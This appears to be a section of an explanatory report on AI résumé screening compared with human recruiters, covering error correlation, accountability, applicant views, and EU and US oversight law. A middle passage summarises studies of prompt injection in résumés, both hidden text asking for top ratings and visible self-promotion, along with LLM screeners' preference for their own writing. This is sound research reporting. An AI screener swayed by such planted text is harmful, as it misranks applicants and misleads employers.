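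Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Employers who use separate algorithms have more evidence between them than employers who all use one algorithm of the same quality, so they hire better people overall. Combining the separate algorithms into one shared score could keep that advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical.

Another objection, cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the model is accurate overall. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* considers people who never had a chance at something they had a claim to, and favours weighted lotteries, which give people with stronger claims a better chance.

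Employers could keep their ranking and still add a little chance. In Smith's interview, Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, advises them to let a random subset of applicants past the screen, mainly to learn what the screen is doing. If each of the four employers in the first example read a random 5% of its rejected files, an applicant whom the model rejected at all four would have a 19% chance of being read by at least one.

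### Are people's mistakes more varied?

Returning selection decisions to people would make employers' errors less alike. Kline and colleagues found that employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names, but the gap varied widely between companies. An applicant who met prejudice at one company could still be judged fairly at another.

People's mistakes are also correlated. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that, even without software, hiring managers who share social biases will wrongly reject similar people. The four recruiters' scores in the Monash experiment correlated at 0.66, although some of that agreement must have reflected real differences between the applicants.

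Even so, less accurate recruiters could be better for applicants as a group. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 40% of good applicants, the software wrongly rejects 30%, and recruiters' errors correlate at 0.5 across employers. Then 13% of good applicants would be rejected by all four employers, compared with 30% if the employers shared the software. But each employer would reject more good applicants and pay more for screening, so an employer acting alone has little reason to choose recruiters. The benefit also shrinks if recruiters see the software's score first and follow it.

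### Applications written for a machine

Applicants respond to automated screening by changing what they submit. A shared model may encourage this, because a trick that works on one employer works on every employer that uses the model. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that averaging several models would make tricks less rewarding, since a trick may raise only one model's score while a real improvement should raise every score.

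The simplest response for applicants is to have AI write the application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites research in which help from writing software improved applicants' résumés and made employers more likely to hire them. Such help may remove an irrelevant disadvantage when a job involves little writing, but when the job requires writing, a polished letter no longer shows that the applicant can write. Replacing the screening software with a human reader doesn't solve this problem, because both judge the same text. A person adds more by getting new evidence, for example by calling a former manager or watching the applicant do a work task.

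#### Text that only the software reads

Some applicants hide text in their résumés, in white letters or a tiny font. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and flagged about 1%. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only extra skills, experience or keywords, not instructions to the model, such as a request for a top rating. In the data that go back furthest, the share of résumés flagged was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

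Zhang and colleagues treat 1% as a lower bound on the share of résumés with hidden text, but their checks suggest that about one flag in seven was a false alarm. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but with a sample of that size, the detectors could still have missed it in up to about 3% of the résumés they passed.

Hidden text can't sway a recruiter who reads the résumé itself, because the recruiter can't see it, but it may mislead one who starts from the software's score and doesn't know why the score is high. Software can check for hidden text more cheaply than people can. Zhang and colleagues' faster detector, which looks for text that would be invisible on the page, costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

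Visible self-promotional text is harder to filter out. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added such text to résumés without adding any new qualifications. It reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it. When applicants differed in quality, it helped less on average but sometimes put a weaker applicant above a stronger one. A recruiter can see such text and discount it, which is most useful when candidates are close, because the software is easiest to sway then.

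#### Models that favour their own writing

Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to trick anyone, simply by writing their résumés with the same model the employer uses for screening. Xu and colleagues had several language models write new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models then screened the résumés, most tended to choose their own version over the human one, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 20% of the self-written résumés made the shortlist, 25% to 32% of those written with the employer's model would.

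Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of two other models, but GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

A human reader can help by not sharing the model's preference for its own writing over people's, although recruiters may also favor polished prose. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a résumé, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, reduced that preference by 17% to 63% without involving a person. An employer can check its own screening by having AI reword a sample of résumés without changing any facts, then seeing whether the scores change. It could test its recruiters the same way.

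## Must a person decide, and what counts as deciding?

Even if software chose better than recruiters for every job, some people would object to letting it decide, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

One reason to have a person decide is that somebody should answer for the decision. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter to justify it, and an employer can discipline a recruiter who acted out of prejudice but cannot discipline a model. Applicants should also be able to contest a decision, so they need reasons they can dispute. A nurse rejected for having no licence can point out that it is listed on the second page of the CV, but would not know what to dispute if told only that the software gave a score of 0.43.

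Others think having a person judge people is a way of respecting them. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. They wrote about criminal trials, where a juror could one day be a defendant. Similarly, a recruiter has been an applicant and knows what a rejection feels like.

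These concerns call for different arrangements. A director could answer for 800 rejections without reading the files by setting the cut-off, publishing the results and taking the blame if the screen proved unfair. Contesting a decision requires a record of the reasons and a person with the power to reverse it, but that person only has to review the cases of applicants who complain. Only respect seems to require a person to consider every applicant, and a glance at each file might not be enough.

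### Do people give better reasons?

Human selectors seldom give applicants much to contest. Most send a standard message, and a recruiter who tried to explain a decision might not know the real reason for it. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were well educated and others were streetwise. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had. They could then give a respectable reason for preferring him, and probably believed it.

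Recruiters' reasons for their decisions may be getting vaguer. Surati and colleagues found that AI-written applications have made recruiters trust applications less and rely more on "vibe checks", which are hard for an applicant to dispute.

An employer that uses a simple formula can tell an applicant exactly which facts lowered the score and by how much. A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, but that reason may not reflect how the model reached it. An applicant's chance to contest a rejection therefore depends more on the kind of tool and on what the employer discloses than on whether a person made the decision.

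### The cost of a less accurate decision

People who receive a worse decision because a human made it also have a complaint. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against such a right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. If recruiters wrongly reject 40 of 100 good applicants and software wrongly rejects 30, guaranteeing a human decision would deny interviews to ten more good applicants, who might not feel respected if they knew this.

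A defender of human decisions can reply that applicants care about more than accuracy. Someone might accept a slightly higher chance of a mistake in exchange for having a person hear their case. That seems reasonable when the difference in accuracy is small or uncertain, as in the Monash experiment, where neither the software nor the recruiters predicted well. It is harder to defend when the difference is large, especially since the applicants who lose out never agreed to the exchange.

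### Taking the blame without having control

Having a person approve each decision may also fail to make anyone properly accountable. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public attention settled on the operators, although the design of the systems had contributed.

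Surati and colleagues found that recruiters often had no control over whether to adopt AI. Managers demanded it, and recruiters also felt they had to keep up with applicants who used it. The researchers also warn that relying on AI erodes recruiters' skills, most severely among junior staff. If a recruiter in this position approves a discriminatory rejection, the employer can blame the recruiter and overlook the people who bought the software and set the workload.

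The manager who decides how many files a recruiter must review in an hour has more influence over the quality of the reviews than the recruiter does. This is an argument for giving reviewers more control, or for holding someone else responsible.

### How applicants judge the process

In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2023, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. Opinion was more divided about letting AI review applications, with 41% opposed and 28% in favour. But 47% thought AI would do better than people at treating all applicants alike, and 15% thought it would do worse.

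Experiments suggest that the type of decision matters. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to read about a workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants considered the two equally fair at tasks such as scheduling, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which they thought required human skills. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023), in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, found that people thought hiring by algorithm alone was less fair than hiring by a person, with or without an algorithm's help. They thought so even when the outcome favoured them, so disappointment at being rejected cannot fully explain the objection.

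*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) examines why people see decisions by algorithms as less fair. Across four laboratory experiments and a larger one in a real organisation, people expected algorithms to leave out personal qualities and context. They therefore thought that an algorithm's decision was based on less accurate information than an identical decision by a person. This objection is partly about accuracy, and an employer can test it. If the software does ignore something important, the employer should add that information or have a person consider it. If it doesn't, telling applicants more about the process might change their minds.

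People's choices can also differ from what they say about a hypothetical employer. When PSG let some applicants choose their interviewer, most chose the AI, but they knew that a person would make the decision, and the AI was available immediately. The two findings are consistent if people object much more to software making the decision than to software asking the questions.

Applicants' opinions can't settle whether a process is fair, because a friendly recruiter may seem fair while rejecting good people for bad reasons. But applicants who distrust a process may withdraw or refuse to accept its result, so an employer has practical as well as moral reasons to care what they think.

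### Europe: a decision based "solely" on software

European data protection law has long limited automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is online recruiting without any human intervention.

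An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's data protection authorities accept, in guidelines revised in 2018, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An applicant to such an employer has a right to have a person consider their case after the decision, if they ask, but not necessarily before it.

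Under the guidelines, the word "solely" does not exempt employers who have a person approve whatever the software recommends. The person's involvement has to be meaningful, which means that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

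The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision.

The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to hiring is an inference. An employer that almost always rejects applicants with low scores resembles the banks, and the vendor of the score resembles SCHUFA. But SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account for many lenders, whereas a recruitment vendor often processes applications on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer may be responsible for the automated decision.

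A later ruling strengthened applicants' right to reasons. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a telephone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A rejected job applicant could, for example, learn that another year of experience would have lifted their score above the cut-off.

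#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

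The Act also requires developers to provide their systems in a way that lets reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, though. In a European Commission experiment, professionals followed a biased AI as often as a fair one, despite a warning.

Neither article requires a person to review every hiring decision. An employer could probably satisfy both by having a capable person monitor the system, with the ability to intervene. The GDPR's test concerns how the employer reached a particular decision, whereas these duties mostly concern whether a person can oversee the system. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

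Under the Act, these duties were to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. European applicants still have some protection during the delay, because Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

### The United States: who made the decision?

No general US federal law requires that a human make hiring decisions. Discrimination law mainly concerns whether an employer treated people differently because of characteristics such as race or age, or used a method that disadvantaged a group without enough justification. The leading case about AI is testing whether a software vendor can share the employer's responsibility.

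Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers using Workday's tools rejected Mobley for more than 100 positions. Workday was not the employer in any of them. Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' "agent", and the court let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025).

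Judge Rita Lin reasoned in that order that Workday would not be an agent if its software merely applied an employer's criteria, like a spreadsheet sorting rows. But she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject. The evidence included a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin saw no reason to distinguish software that makes decisions from people who make them, since doing so could severely weaken discrimination law.

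In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step low. Mobley had to allege a unified policy, in this case the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

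#### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and sets up the features itself, and that each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge whether Workday acted as an agent separately for each job.

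Recruiters' discretion can help Workday in court even if it didn't help the applicants. US courts generally let people sue as a class only if their claims share a common question. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had used their own discretion in pay and promotion decisions. If recruiters' discretion likewise leaves the Workday applicants without a common question, they would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

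Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. According to the company, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail everywhere, so these matching outcomes do not show that the features had no effect. A comparison of rejection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age.

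These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. It will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Even if Workday wins, the individual claims and claims against employers could continue.

### New York City: how much weight did the score have?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool before using it. The law does not require a person to make or review the decision.

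Human discretion instead determines whether the law applies at all. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define that narrowly, to cover an employer that does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people

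An employer can therefore escape the audit by stating that its recruiters give the score no more weight than they give experience or education. Outsiders can hardly check this, and the recruiters themselves may not know how much a score influenced them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had decided it did not cover them.

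The definition also exempts some tools that could do harm. In the US experiment on biased advice, people could have described the AI's recommendations as one factor among several while reproducing almost all of the bias.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills reports that the New York State Comptroller called it ineffective in a December 2025 audit, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using a tool without an audit for thirty days could therefore cost up to $44,000, which would matter to a small firm but not to a large one.

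### Connecticut: did the software change the outcome?

Connecticut uses a broader test. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". The output can be a ranking, score or recommendation, and it need not outweigh all the other factors. So a recruiter who considers a score alongside five other factors may still be using a tool the law covers.

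An employer that puts such a tool into use on or after 1 October 2027 must give applicants a written notice before the decision. The notice must name the tool and describe its purpose, the kinds of personal data it uses, the sources of that data and how the tool will assess it. The employer may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the applicant that it has done so and on what basis.

An applicant learns from this notice how the employer will choose, but not why it rejected them. The Act's hiring provisions give applicants no right to a later explanation or to human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice duties. For violations up to the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give the employer 60 days to correct them.

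The provision on discrimination took effect earlier, on 1 October 2026. An employer's use of automated technology is not a defence against a discrimination complaint. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. The provision makes the employer responsible without requiring it to involve a person in every decision, and gives it a reason to test the tool before anyone complains.

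### California: review before dismissal, but not before rejection

California came close to requiring human review in hiring. The legislature's *CA SB7* would have regulated hiring, among other decisions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad and that it would impose notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools."

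Its successor, SB 947, leaves out hiring. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on relying on AI for firing decisions. The text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), is less strict. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must drop the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

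The corroboration can come from independent evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. But the law also lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. If a system wrongly records that a driver missed 20 deliveries, a reviewer who checks its recommendation against that record will confirm the mistake, while calling the customers would provide independent evidence.

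Under the law, once someone has shown in enforcement proceedings that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that relied primarily on a system must also tell the employee and give them the name or contact details of a person to ask about it. The penalty is only $500 per violation, and *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, notes that workers themselves cannot sue under the law.

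Job applicants in California have some protection. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that state rules against discrimination by automated employment tools have applied since October 2025. But applicants rejected because of a score will have no right to human review, unlike employees dismissed because of one. One defence of this difference is that employees have more to lose. Another is that firms dismiss far fewer people than they reject, so reviewing dismissals is more practical.

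### 300 rejections in an hour

Suppose a recruiter opens a list of 300 applicants whom software has marked for rejection. The screen shows a name, a score and a one-line reason for each. The recruiter approves all 300 rejections in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, without opening a CV. A person has technically made every decision, so on paper there is a human in the loop, but the legal tests differ on whether this counts as a human decision.

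| Law | Main test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did a person have a meaningful influence? | Probably an automated decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Can a capable person oversee the system effectively? | Employer probably falls short if it sets this pace |
| New York City | Did the score outweigh everything else? | Covered, so the employer needs an audit and must notify applicants |
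| Connecticut, for tools put into use from October 2027 | Did the output meaningfully alter the outcome? | Covered, so the employer must notify applicants beforehand |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Did a person corroborate the output? | Does not cover applicants |
| US discrimination law | Did the process unlawfully disadvantage a group? | Depends on whom it rejected |

Under the GDPR, whether a person made the decision does not depend on the pace of review alone. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm that a licence is missing if the screen shows that part of the CV, but not to check a vaguer reason for rejection. Reading all 300 files at two and a half minutes each would take 12.5 hours.

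If a recruiter reverses none of the software's decisions in one day, that is only weak evidence that the recruiter isn't checking them. If the software wrongly rejects one applicant in 100, a careful recruiter would find about three mistakes in 300 decisions, but might find none. After 3,000 decisions, the recruiter should have found about 30. A regulator that saw no reversals by then could reasonably conclude that nobody was checking.

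If the rejections are automated decisions, the employer might argue that automation was necessary for the contract. This argument is plausible with tens of thousands of applicants but weak with 300, whom two people could assess properly in a day. Even if it succeeded, every applicant would still have the right to ask for a person to review the decision.

In New York, the employer could not easily claim that the score was a minor factor, because the recruiter considered hardly anything else. But the employer could comply by having the tool audited and telling applicants about it, and the recruiter would not have to slow down.

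Connecticut's test is harder to apply to individuals. An applicant without a required licence would have been rejected anyway, so the software arguably did not change that outcome. But the employer must send the notice before the decision, when it cannot know whose outcome the software will change, so notifying everyone would be safest.

If the 300 people were California employees whom the system had recommended for dismissal, the recruiter's approval would probably not be enough. In *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote that simply clicking "approve" was unlikely to satisfy an earlier version of the bill. If each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000.

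Under US discrimination law, staff approvals do not protect the employer if the process unlawfully excluded older or Black applicants. The approvals might matter more to the vendor, because Workday's argument that employers' own staff make the decisions would be weaker in a case where the staff approved one rejection every 12 seconds.

### Can people do what oversight rules require?

Laws that depend on human review assume that people can do it well. The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) challenges this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the GDPR. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that people must keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

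Green argues that research gives little reason to expect policies requiring human oversight of algorithms to work. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations and training have not reliably helped. The policies also do harm by giving people a false sense of security about unsafe tools. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will catch its errors, then blame that person when they don't. This lets the agency and the vendor avoid asking whether anyone should use the algorithm at all.

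Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Lenders improved on a machine's credit recommendations, and emergency doctors knew things about their patients that a score left out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out when to expect a person to oversee a system effectively. The person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The recruiter with 300 rejections has the power to stop any of them, but not the time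 to find out which ones to stop. Lawmakers could regulate how much time and information reviewers get instead of giving up on oversight.

People can also value human review for reasons other than catching errors. An applicant who appeals brings new information, such as a licence that the software missed, so the reviewer does not have to guess where the software went wrong. Green's evidence is mostly about people who supervise algorithms without such information, so it is a stronger objection to routine approval than to a right of appeal. However, an appeal helps only applicants who know they can appeal and have the confidence to do so.

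Removing the reviewer but keeping the tool would not answer Green's objection either. A model that unfairly rejects older applicants will continue to do so without a reviewer. The proposal only makes sense together with the power to refuse a tool. Government agencies can give the public that power more easily than private employers can, since few companies would let the public vote on their hiring software.

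An employer could still adopt the requirement for evidence, for example by planting known mistakes among the 300 rejections. If the recruiter missed most of them, the employer could give the recruiter more time, reject fewer people automatically or stop using the software for rejections.
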